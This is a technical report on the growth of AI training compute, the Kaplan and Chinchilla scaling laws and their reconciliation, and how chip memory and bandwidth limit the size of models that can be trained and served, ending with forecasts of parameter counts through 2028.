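Faster chips and larger numbers of them thus contributed about equally to the growth in cluster speed. Faster chips account for a larger share of this growth than of the growth in training compute, because training compute also depends on training time. The speed of company-owned clusters, measured in whichever number format was fastest, grew by a factor of about 3 a year, more than that of government clusters. Multiplying this by 1.4 for longer training runs gives 4.2, the factor by which training compute grew each year from 2018 to 2024. The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but these trends fit the evidence from training runs well.

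In 2019, the leading system was Summit, at a US government laboratory, which had 27,648 V100s and needed 13 megawatts of power. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, 300 megawatts and about $7 billion of hardware. In November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, 7.5 times the chip count of 20 months earlier. That is an increase of more than 3 times a year, so there is no sign yet that growth at the largest sites is slowing.

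A single data center can now support a far larger training run than any with a published compute estimate. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days the original took. One run using all of that capacity over the same period would total about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the estimate for Grok 4.

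### Power, memory and capital

Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint on further growth. Speed per watt in leading clusters improved only 1.34 times a year, so a developer that wants four times as much computing speed each year needs about three times as much electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year while its datacentre capacity roughly tripled, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

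The largest individual sites are approaching one gigawatt, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. A developer that wants a new one in late 2028 therefore has to begin in 2026. Spreading a training run over several sites reduces the need for one large power supply, but it also slows communication, which can lower utilisation. OpenAI staff have said they had to do this for GPT-4.5 because no single cluster was large enough.

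Memory can limit the supply of chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged beside a GPU. Nvidia can't ship a GPU without it. If each generation of chips carries more memory than the last, HBM production has to grow faster than chip production.

Capital is the broadest constraint. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that investment in AI chips and datacentres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so it can still grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. But if two leading developers start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years, and they would soon have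 to slow to the industry's pace. For the world total to quadruple each year, investors would have to more than double their spending annually, even with better chips.

GPUs already show a sign of scarcity, as Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting one had risen about 30% that year. A rise like that can cancel much of a year's improvement in price-performance for developers that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do.

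### Where the compute goes

A developer with four times as many chips may not do a pretraining run four times as large. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows, and it increasingly includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is trained to make successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI reports that until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. After September 2024, new methods made it worthwhile to use far more compute for reinforcement learning. OpenAI prioritized post-training for GPT-5, and Epoch AI believes the model used less total training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

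Experiments and customers also need chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. Pilz and colleagues found that in their data for 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the speed that the largest known training runs needed.

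OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If all of them could work on one run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would do about 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Suppose, for illustration, that half the fleet serves users, a third of the rest trains models for release, and half of that third does pretraining. The pretraining run then gets a twelfth of the fleet and reaches about 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the fleet doubled but pretraining's share halved, the run would be no larger.

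Something like this may already have happened at xAI. When it launched Grok 4, the company indicated that it had pretrained the model with the same amount of compute as its predecessor, Grok 3, and that the additional training was reinforcement learning.

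## From training compute to parameter count

A developer that knows how much training compute it can afford still has to choose between a larger model and more text. In a dense model, where every token passes through every parameter, a simple formula links the three quantities:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula therefore gives 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the total OpenAI disclosed.

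Under the formula, the same compute budget can train models of many sizes. A budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, could train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 83 trillion tokens, or one with 10 trillion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens. A forecaster also needs to know which split works best, and the two best-known answers differ widely.

### Where the 6 comes from

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives it for the transformer, the type of network used in almost all language models. Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition in the forward pass, which predicts the next token.

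Training then compares the model's prediction with the real next token and works backwards through the layers to calculate how to correct each parameter. This backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One calculates the corrections to a layer's parameters, and the other passes the error back to the previous layer. For each token, the backward pass therefore adds four operations per parameter to the forward pass's two, for a total of six. Using a finished model requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2*N* FLOP per token.

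The formula leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, this increases the compute for the forward pass by a fraction of about *n*/(12*d*), where *n* is the length of the text in tokens and *d* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. With *d* at 8,192, attention adds only 2% for a text of 2,048 tokens, but it doubles the compute for a text of about 98,000. The formula therefore underestimates the compute needed to train on very long documents.

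### Kaplan's rule

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of up to 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. A standard run had 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each. For every amount of compute, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss, and found that the best size grew as

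*N* ∝ *C*^0.73

With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. Large models learned more from each token than small ones, so it seemed best to train a very large model and stop long before it had learned everything it could.

This rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several models that followed it. In the next two years, developers trained models with 178 billion, 280 billion and 530 billion parameters, each on roughly 300 billion tokens.

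### Hoffmann's rule

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at Google's DeepMind concluded that these models were much too large for their compute. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

One method was to train each of a fixed set of model sizes for four different lengths of time and find which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best size grew as *C*^0.50.

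Another method fixed the compute instead. The team chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes with each. A model that is too small can't learn much from the text, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has seen enough. The loss plotted against model size therefore forms a valley, with the best size at the bottom. Across the nine budgets, the best size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.49.

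The last method fitted a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text. Substituting *D* = *C*/(6*N*) and setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest when

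*αA*/*N*^*α* = *βB*/*D*^*β*

and it follows that the best size grows as *C*^(*β*/(*α* + *β*)). If *α* and *β* are equal, the exponent is exactly one half, and parameters and text should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave 0.46.

That last fit contained mistakes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published charts and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. The confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, as they would have required over 600,000 experiments. Their corrected fit agrees with the other two methods.

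Hoffmann and colleagues also tested their rule on a large model. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The team used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher. This is persuasive evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute, though two large runs aren't enough to determine the best size exactly.

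Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb. Putting *D* = 20*N* into the compute formula gives *C* = 120*N*², so

*N* = √(*C*/120)

With GPT-3's compute, this gives 51 billion parameters and about 1 trillion tokens, less than a third of the parameters that GPT-3 actually has.

### Why the two rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets how much the model's parameters change at each training step. Developers usually reduce it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues spread the reduction over 131 billion tokens for every model, so a measurement early in a run was taken while the learning rate was still high.

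That explanation was mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, then changed the set-up one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The exponents below are for one of their two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer | 0.71 |
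| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning rate to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and other settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had already corrected their published exponent for batch size. Their uncorrected exponent was 0.88.

Three changes account for most of the fall. The first is counting the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a prediction and which Kaplan and colleagues had left out. This layer makes up about 10% of the larger models in Porian's experiments but 90% of the smallest. Omitting it made small models look even smaller, so the best model size seemed to rise more steeply with compute.

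During warm-up, the opening part of a run, the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the whole ideal run for some small models. Those models needed extra text to finish it, which again made the amount of text seem to grow too slowly with compute. A fixed batch size also hurt small models, because each step used so many tokens that their runs had only a few hundred steps.

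*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They excluded embeddings, the parameters that convert each token into a list of numbers. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model, but they make up half of one with about 20 million parameters. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study with Kaplan's counting method and model sizes, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't.

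The two explanations overlap, and both support Hoffmann's exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also supports it, finding that the best model size grows as the square root of compute in Farseer, a separate collection of training runs.

The ratio of 20 is less certain than the exponent. Porian's final set-up gave 14 to 16 tokens per parameter on one dataset and 11 to 22 on the other. The ratio also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that in most of its set-ups, the best number of bytes of text per parameter stayed constant as compute grew. If that number were 80, a developer whose tokens average four bytes would need 20 tokens per parameter, and one whose tokens average five bytes would need 16. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in set-up and curve fitting can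 lead to significantly different conclusions.

### The best size for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

These disagreements grow when a forecaster extends the rules to recent budgets. The last two rows use the constants that Pearce and Song list for Hoffmann's formula.

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | about 110 trillion | about 1 trillion | about 0.01 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 20 |
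| Hoffmann's formula, original constants | 0.9 trillion | 94 trillion | 106 |
| Hoffmann's formula, corrected constants | 2.3 trillion | 36 trillion | 16 |

Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their rule would break down, and it gives an absurd answer here. Their laws began to contradict each other at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP and a trillion parameters, although the researchers thought either number could be off by a factor of ten.

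The difference between the last two rows comes entirely from the fitting mistake. Over so many orders of magnitude of compute, the small difference between exponents of 0.46 and 0.51 changes the model size by a factor of 2.6.

About 2 trillion parameters is therefore a reasonable estimate for a dense model, but it is a long extrapolation. The budget is about 850 times Chinchilla's and more than 150,000 times the largest in Hoffmann's valley experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best size grows more slowly at high compute, which would make 2 trillion too high.

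### What faster chips add to model size

If the best model size grows as *C*^*a*, its doubling time is compute's doubling time divided by *a*. FP16 speed per chip has doubled every 1.43 years. If compute grew only at that rate, model size would double every 1.43 / 0.5 ≈ 2.9 years under Hoffmann's rule and every 1.43 / 0.73 ≈ 2 years under Kaplan's.

The square root greatly reduces the advantage of GPUs over Moore's law. The table assumes that a developer keeps the number of chips, their utilisation and the training time constant for five years, so that only chip speed changes.

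| Growth in chip speed | Compute after 5 years | Parameters, Hoffmann's rule | Parameters, Kaplan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.3% a year, the FP16 trend | 11.3 times | 3.4 times | 5.9 times |
| Doubling every two years | 5.7 times | 2.4 times | 3.5 times |
| Ratio between the two | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Under Hoffmann's rule, five years of chip speeds growing faster than Moore's law make the best model only 1.4 times larger than it would otherwise be. A forecaster who assumes that parameter counts grow as fast as chip speed would predict an 11-fold increase instead of a 3.4-fold one.

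Even the factor of 1.4 requires a budget that rises with chip prices. On a fixed budget, the 40.8% annual growth in FP16 speed per dollar allows only 2.4 times the parameters after five years, the same as if speed per dollar doubled every two years.

### How developers depart from the rule

The 20-token rule minimizes training loss for a given training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only in that sense. Developers also have to pay to serve the model, and they may not have enough text or may want to use compute for other kinds of training. Each row below makes one illustrative change to a plan for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

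| Change | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None: a dense model with 20 tokens per parameter | 2.0 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| 80 tokens per parameter, to make serving cheaper | 1.0 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| Mixture of experts, one parameter in eight active, 60 tokens per active parameter | 1.2 trillion | 9.4 trillion |
| Only 20 trillion tokens available, each used once | 4.2 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
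| Half the compute spent on reinforcement learning | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Algorithms that make equally better use of parameters and text | 2.0 trillion | 2.0 trillion |

### Training small models for longer

Training a model on more text than the compute-optimal amount, called overtraining, lowers both total and active parameters. At *r* tokens per parameter, *N* = √(*C*/(6*r*)), so quadrupling the tokens per parameter halves the model's size.

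Overtraining is only slightly less efficient, because the loss curves in Hoffmann's experiments are fairly flat near the best model size. With the corrected constants, halving the best size and doubling the text raises the avoidable loss (everything above *E*) by about 3%. A developer can keep the loss the same by training the half-size model on 2.5 times as much text as the best-size model. That takes about 26% more training compute, but each token then costs half as much to serve.

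The extra training reduces total compute if people use the model enough. For a compute-optimal model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the extra training takes about 1.56*ND* FLOP. Serving a token takes 2*N* FLOP with the original model and *N* with the smaller one, so the smaller model uses less compute overall once it has served about 1.56*D* tokens. If *D* is 36 trillion, that is about 56 trillion tokens.

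Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) did a fuller version of this calculation in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, including real-world costs. They recommend that developers who expect around a billion requests train smaller models for longer. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But scaling laws fitted at ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of more text at such high ratios, so the break-even point for very small models probably comes later than the simple formula suggests.

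Developers had already gone far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a small model, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter, and Google's Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion, or about 890. Llama 2 7B therefore used about 14 times the recommended amount of text. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes these tokens-per-parameter ratios as multiples of the recommended ratio.

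Roberts and colleagues argue for even more overtraining when a model can try each problem several times. With a fixed amount of compute per problem, a smaller model gets more attempts:

attempts = compute per problem / 2*N*

This simplified formula counts only the compute for one token per attempt. The idea was tested on 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. One comparison gave all the models the same compute for training and the same small amount for answering. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters had about 27 attempts per question and succeeded 49.9% of the time. The best model near the usual ratio, with 455 million parameters, had about two attempts and succeeded 27.3% of the time.

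The overtrained models did best on all eight tests, even after further training on particular tasks, though that training slightly reduced the best amount of overtraining. However, the scoring counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, which is realistic for programs that a computer can test but much less so for essays or advice. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result is much better evidence for the direction of the change at the frontier than for its size.

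### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts usually raises total parameters and lowers active ones, and only the active ones count as *N* in the 6*ND* formula.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, measured the effect at Amazon with models of up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. They define sparsity as the share of parameters that a token does not use:

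*S* = 1 − *N*_active/*N*_total

At every compute budget Sarkar and colleagues examined, greater sparsity raised the best total size, lowered the best active size and reduced the loss. These trends agree with those in an earlier study, *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025). The loss kept falling up to about 98% sparsity, the highest level they tested, so a forecaster can't calculate a best total size from training compute alone.

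Hardware limits sparsity because very sparse models split the work into many small matrix multiplications and send more data between chips, which lowers utilisation. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of four servers with B200 GPUs running for five days. Based on compute alone, the best model was the sparsest one allowed, at 98.5%. But above 96% sparsity, the servers could not complete the planned training in that time. When the calculation included utilisation, a less sparse model had a lower loss.

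*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) finds that there is an optimal level of sparsity even when hardware costs are ignored, with about seven experts active per token. Its models had at most 9 billion total parameters, so Sarkar's larger experiments seem a better guide to large models. Both studies still give developers a reason to stop adding experts at some point.

The best parameter count may also grow faster than the square root of compute. In Sarkar's fitted law, adding parameters reduces the penalty for too few parameters more slowly than adding text reduces the penalty for too little text. At a fixed sparsity, this implies that the best size grows as compute to a power between about 0.55 and 0.66, so an 11.3-fold increase in compute would allow 3.8 to 5 times the parameters instead of 3.4. This is weak evidence against the square root, because the data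 don't determine the exponents for size precisely.

### Limited text

A shortage of text pushes both total and active parameters up. Under the 20-token rule, text has to grow as fast as the model, and Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate for a 10-trillion-parameter model is 216 trillion tokens. If a developer has a fixed amount of text and uses each token once, any extra compute has to go into parameters:

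*N* = *C*/(6*D*)

Size then grows in direct proportion to compute, so the 11.3-fold increase from five years of faster chips would make the model 11.3 times as large.

With the corrected constants, spending 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 4.2 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens raises the avoidable loss by only about 2% compared with the best split. But if the model grows further while the amount of text stays fixed, the part of the loss due to limited text doesn't shrink, and each extra parameter helps less. A larger model also costs more to serve. A developer might prefer to train a smaller model on the same text several times. Hoffmann's rule doesn't cover that case, because all the runs behind it used less than one full pass through the data.

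### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". It reduces the number of total and active parameters in the model that customers use, because the student can learn more from the teacher's outputs than from ordinary text alone. The developer still has to train the teacher, so the largest model it owns may be much bigger than the one it sells.

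Running the teacher can take more computation than training the student. If the student has *N* parameters and a dense teacher has 10*N*, the teacher uses 2 × 10*N* = 20*N* FLOP per token to process every training token once, while training the student uses 6*N*. An estimate based only on the student's parameter count and the amount of training text would leave out more than three-quarters of the computation, even before counting the teacher's own training.

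Reinforcement learning also tends to lower both counts. Under the square-root rule, a developer that moves half its pretraining compute to reinforcement learning should make the model 1.4 times smaller. Generating a token takes about 2*N* FLOP and learning from it about 6*N*, so a model with fewer active parameters can also make more attempts at a problem with the same compute. A mixture of experts can reduce the compute per token without reducing total parameters.

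It is still unclear how much reinforcement learning should reduce the best model size. Hoffmann's law covers only pretraining, and Roberts and colleagues leave a full treatment of later training stages to future work.

### Algorithmic progress

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Hoffmann's rule was one such advance. Ho and colleagues calculate that replacing Kaplan's rule with it reduced the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of two to four.

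Ho and colleagues separate the gains by treating better algorithms as if they multiplied a model's parameters and its training text. A model with *N* parameters trained on an amount of text *D* performs like an older model with *N*_eff parameters trained on *D*_eff. Multiplying the gain in effective parameters by the gain in effective text gives the gain in effective compute.

Algorithmic progress lowers the number of parameters a model needs to reach a given level of performance. If the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, which is the central estimate, it would fall by a factor of about 140 in five years. If the saving came equally from parameters and training text, the model would need about a twelfth of each.

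If new algorithms make parameters and text equally more effective, the best model size for a fixed amount of compute stays roughly the same and the model performs better. If they mainly improve the use of text, the developer needs less of it and can train a larger model with the same compute. If they mainly improve the use of parameters, the best model is smaller. Taking the square root of effective compute therefore gives a forecast of effective parameters, which measure performance, rather than of the model's actual parameter count.

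Some new designs increase total parameters directly. *JTok* (2026) adds parameters that the model looks up for each token, which takes very little arithmetic. The design has 50 of these for every ordinary parameter, and reportedly needs 35% less compute than a mixture of experts to reach the same loss. The largest test used only 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the saving may not carry over to frontier models. But if it does, total parameters could rise about 50-fold while training compute per token hardly changes.

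## How memory limits the size of a model in use

Parameters that add almost nothing to training compute still take up memory whenever the model runs. A developer can therefore train a model that is too large to serve (run for users) at an acceptable speed and price. During training, tens of thousands of chips can process different pieces of text at the same time, with no user waiting for the results. When a chatbot writes a reply, the model must finish each token before starting the next, while the user waits.

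### How much memory a model needs

The parameters alone take up

bytes = total parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters stored in 4 bits each needs 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB), of memory. In 16 bits it would need 5.6 TB. In a mixture of experts, all the parameters count toward this requirement, because the next token may need any of the experts.

A server also needs working memory for each user's text. To avoid processing a whole conversation again for every new token, it keeps intermediate results for all the earlier ones, which engineers call the key-value cache. The cache takes up

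bytes = users × tokens per user × bytes per token

The last term varies widely between model designs. Suppose it is 50,000 bytes and each user has 100,000 tokens of text. Each user's cache then takes 5 gigabytes (GB), and the caches for 280 users take 1.4 TB, as much as the model itself.

An 8-GPU H100 server has 0.64 TB of HBM. The 2.8-trillion-parameter model needs three such servers, or five if half the memory is set aside for caches. A server with eight B200s has about 1.5 TB, which just fits the parameters and leaves room for the caches of fewer than 30 of these users. A 72-GPU rack of Nvidia's GB200 system has about 14 TB, enough for the model and the caches of about 2,500 users.

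### How long each token takes

To generate a token, the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory. However fast their arithmetic is, this sets a minimum:

time per token ≥ bytes read / memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read each second. In the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov (2026) puts it at 1 TB a second for each stack of memory in a GB200. With eight stacks per GPU, the rack reads 576 TB a second, so it can read 1.4 TB in 2.4 milliseconds. That would allow about 410 tokens a second for each user. Eight B200s take 22 milliseconds, which allows about 46 tokens a second.

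The H100 servers are slower still. If five of them hold successive layers of the model, each token passes through one server after another, so their reading times add up. A sixth server would add memory but wouldn't reduce the time per token. At Nesov's figure of 32 TB a second per server, reading the model takes 44 milliseconds per token, which gives 23 tokens a second.

Real speeds are lower because the chips also read the caches, do the arithmetic and exchange results. Developers recover some of the lost speed by having the model propose several tokens and check them in a single pass. Nesov assumes this makes generation three times as fast.

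### Sharing the cost among users

Once the chips have fetched a parameter, they can use it for many users at once. But each user's cache is useful only to that user. If *W* is the size of the parameters in bytes, *K* the size of one cache and *B* the number of users served together, the chips read

*W*/*B* + *K*

bytes for each token they generate. The table uses the same model and caches on a GB200 rack.

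| Users served together | Bytes read per token generated | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,405 GB | 2.4 milliseconds |
| 28 | 55 GB | 2.7 milliseconds |
| 280 | 10 GB | 4.9 milliseconds |
| 2,400 | 5.6 GB | 23 milliseconds |

Going from one user to 280 cuts the data read from memory per token by a factor of 140 and only doubles each user's wait. Beyond that, each user's cache accounts for most of the reading, so adding users reduces the reading per token only slightly. For a mixture of experts, the reduction is smaller at first, because a single user needs only a few experts per token, while a large group needs nearly all.

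These calculations also explain a common rule of thumb, that parameters should fill at most about half the memory. When parameters take up much less memory than the caches, shrinking the model hardly makes tokens cheaper. A developer can then increase the total number of parameters at little extra cost, as long as the number of active parameters stays the same.

### The memory wall

GPU memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and bandwidth of the memory on Nvidia's datacentre GPUs doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years between 2007 and 2025. That is about 23% a year, well below Moore's law, even with the gain from switching to HBM, which Nvidia first used in 2016. Over ten years, memory at this rate grows about eightfold, while FP16 speed at 62.3% a year grows 127-fold.

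The number of operations a chip can do for each byte it reads has therefore doubled about every two and a half years. Engineers call the resulting bottleneck the memory wall. A program that does few operations per byte leaves most of a new chip's arithmetic units idle.

Token generation is limited by memory bandwidth unless the chip serves many users at once. Each 4-bit parameter takes up half a byte and needs two operations per user, so the chip does four operations per user for each byte it reads. A B200 can do 10,000 trillion FP4 operations a second and read 8 TB a second from memory, which is 1,250 operations per byte. It therefore needs about 310 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy with a dense model, and about 2,500 with a model that uses only one parameter in eight for each token. The chip's memory may not have room for all the users' KV caches.

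Memory bandwidth has grown faster than its long-run trend in the newest chips, but capacity has not. By Nesov's figures, Rubin has a bandwidth of 22 TB a second, 2.75 times that of the B200 two years earlier. Its FP16 speed grew less than that, so bandwidth limits 16-bit work slightly less than before, but its FP4 speed grew more. A Rubin rack holds 20 TB of memory, the same as the GB300 rack before it.

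### Linking chips into larger groups

Chips can pool their memory to serve a larger model if the links between them are fast enough. A scale-up domain is a group of chips linked so quickly that they can work on one model almost as a single device. For H100s it is the 8-GPU server, and for GB200s it is the 72-GPU rack. The GB200 rack has about 22 times as much memory as the H100 server, although each GPU has only 2.4 times as much. A forecast based only on memory per chip would therefore underestimate growth in the size of models that companies can serve.

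| Scale-up domain | HBM | Share needed for 1.4 TB of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 8-GPU H100 server | 0.64 TB | 219% |
| 8-GPU B200 server | 1.5 TB | 91% |
| 72-GPU GB200 rack | 14 TB | 10% |
| Kyber rack, as first announced | 147 TB | 1% |

Kyber is the rack that Nvidia designed for Rubin Ultra. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* put its memory at about 150 TB, which matches what Nvidia showed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*, each rack was to have 144 packages with 1 TB of memory each. This makes 147 TB if each package has 1,024 GB.

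Some accounts of Kyber give a much larger memory capacity. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* lists 365 TB of "fast memory", and Lockwood notes that Nvidia's slides gave either 365 or 150 TB. The higher figure probably includes slower memory attached to the rack's CPUs, so it is the wrong one for this calculation.

Even 147 TB now looks too high. In a later post, Nesov expects memory stacks of 12 layers instead of 16, which would cut the rack's memory to 110 TB. If Nvidia has also replaced the four-die package with a two-die one, as reported, 144 of the smaller packages would hold about 55 TB.

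The name "NVL576" has also changed meaning. In 2025, it referred to a single Kyber rack with 576 dies. According to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, by March 2026 it referred to a system of several racks connected by optical links. Combining a memory figure for one version with a date for the other would describe a machine that Nvidia never planned.

The date is also in dispute. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis said that Kyber had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028, because a large circuit board in the middle of the rack was hard to manufacture. The optical system was also likely to be late or scarce. As a fallback, Nvidia planned to bolt two of its current racks together, but cancelled the plan after cloud companies objected to the awkward layout, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*.

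Nvidia denied the delay, as TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026) reported. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (Tu, 2026) reported that suppliers in Taiwan said the problem was unlikely to affect the chips themselves. They may well be right, but model size depends on the rack as much as on the chip.

### Nesov's argument about model size

Nesov has argued that the practical size of models follows the memory in a scale-up domain. *Musings on reported cost of compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) predicted that models would have ten times more total parameters in 2026, because developers were moving from 8-GPU servers with 0.64–1.44 TB of memory to racks with 14–20 TB.

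The 2026 post turns this into a calculation. A model may be larger than one domain, in which case several domains hold successive parts of it and each token passes through them in turn. Let *T* be the time a domain needs to read all its memory, and suppose that parameters fill half of it and caches the other half. A token passing through *N* domains waits *T*/2 in each for the parameters. It also waits for the caches, but each domain is then working on only one *N*th of the users, so over the whole journey this adds just one more *T*/2:

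time per pass = (*N* + 1) × *T*/2

Nesov sets a target of 80 tokens a second. If each pass yields three tokens, it can take up to 37.5 milliseconds, so *N* + 1 can be at most 75/*T*, with *T* in milliseconds. A GB200 rack takes 24 milliseconds to read its memory, so *N* is at most 2 and a model can span up to two racks.

If half of a domain's memory holds parameters and each parameter takes half a byte, the domain can hold one trillion parameters per terabyte of memory. Two GB200 racks with 13.8 TB each can serve a model of about 27 trillion parameters. The years in the table are about a year after each system's release, to give companies time to install enough of them. The last column is Nesov's estimate of the model size that suits the available training compute.

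| Year | System | Time to read its memory | Systems in line | Memory limit, total parameters | Size from training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 server | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion | about 1.4 trillion |
| 2024 | H200 server | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| 2025 | GB200 rack | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion | 7.2 trillion |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion | 10 trillion |
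| 2027 | Rubin rack | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | Kyber rack | about 13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion | 240 trillion |

The limit on model size depends as much on memory bandwidth as on capacity, though the simpler version of the argument left out bandwidth. The GB300 has more memory than the GB200 but a lower limit, because its full memory takes longer to read. Rubin's faster memory quadruples the limit without adding capacity.

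In the table, memory clearly limited the best model only in 2024, when the best model for the available training compute was almost four times as large as the servers could handle at the target speed. In every later row, the model that developers have the compute to train is smaller than the one they could serve. Nesov still expects memory to matter in 2027, because it rules out a sparser design with one in thirty parameters active and 96 trillion parameters in total.

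### How far to trust the dates

In the shortform post, Nesov suggested that Google and Anthropic might have flagship models with tens of trillions of parameters by the end of 2026 or the start of 2027. Nesov revised this in the later post, to about 10 trillion parameters for the largest models of 2026 and 30 trillion in 2027.

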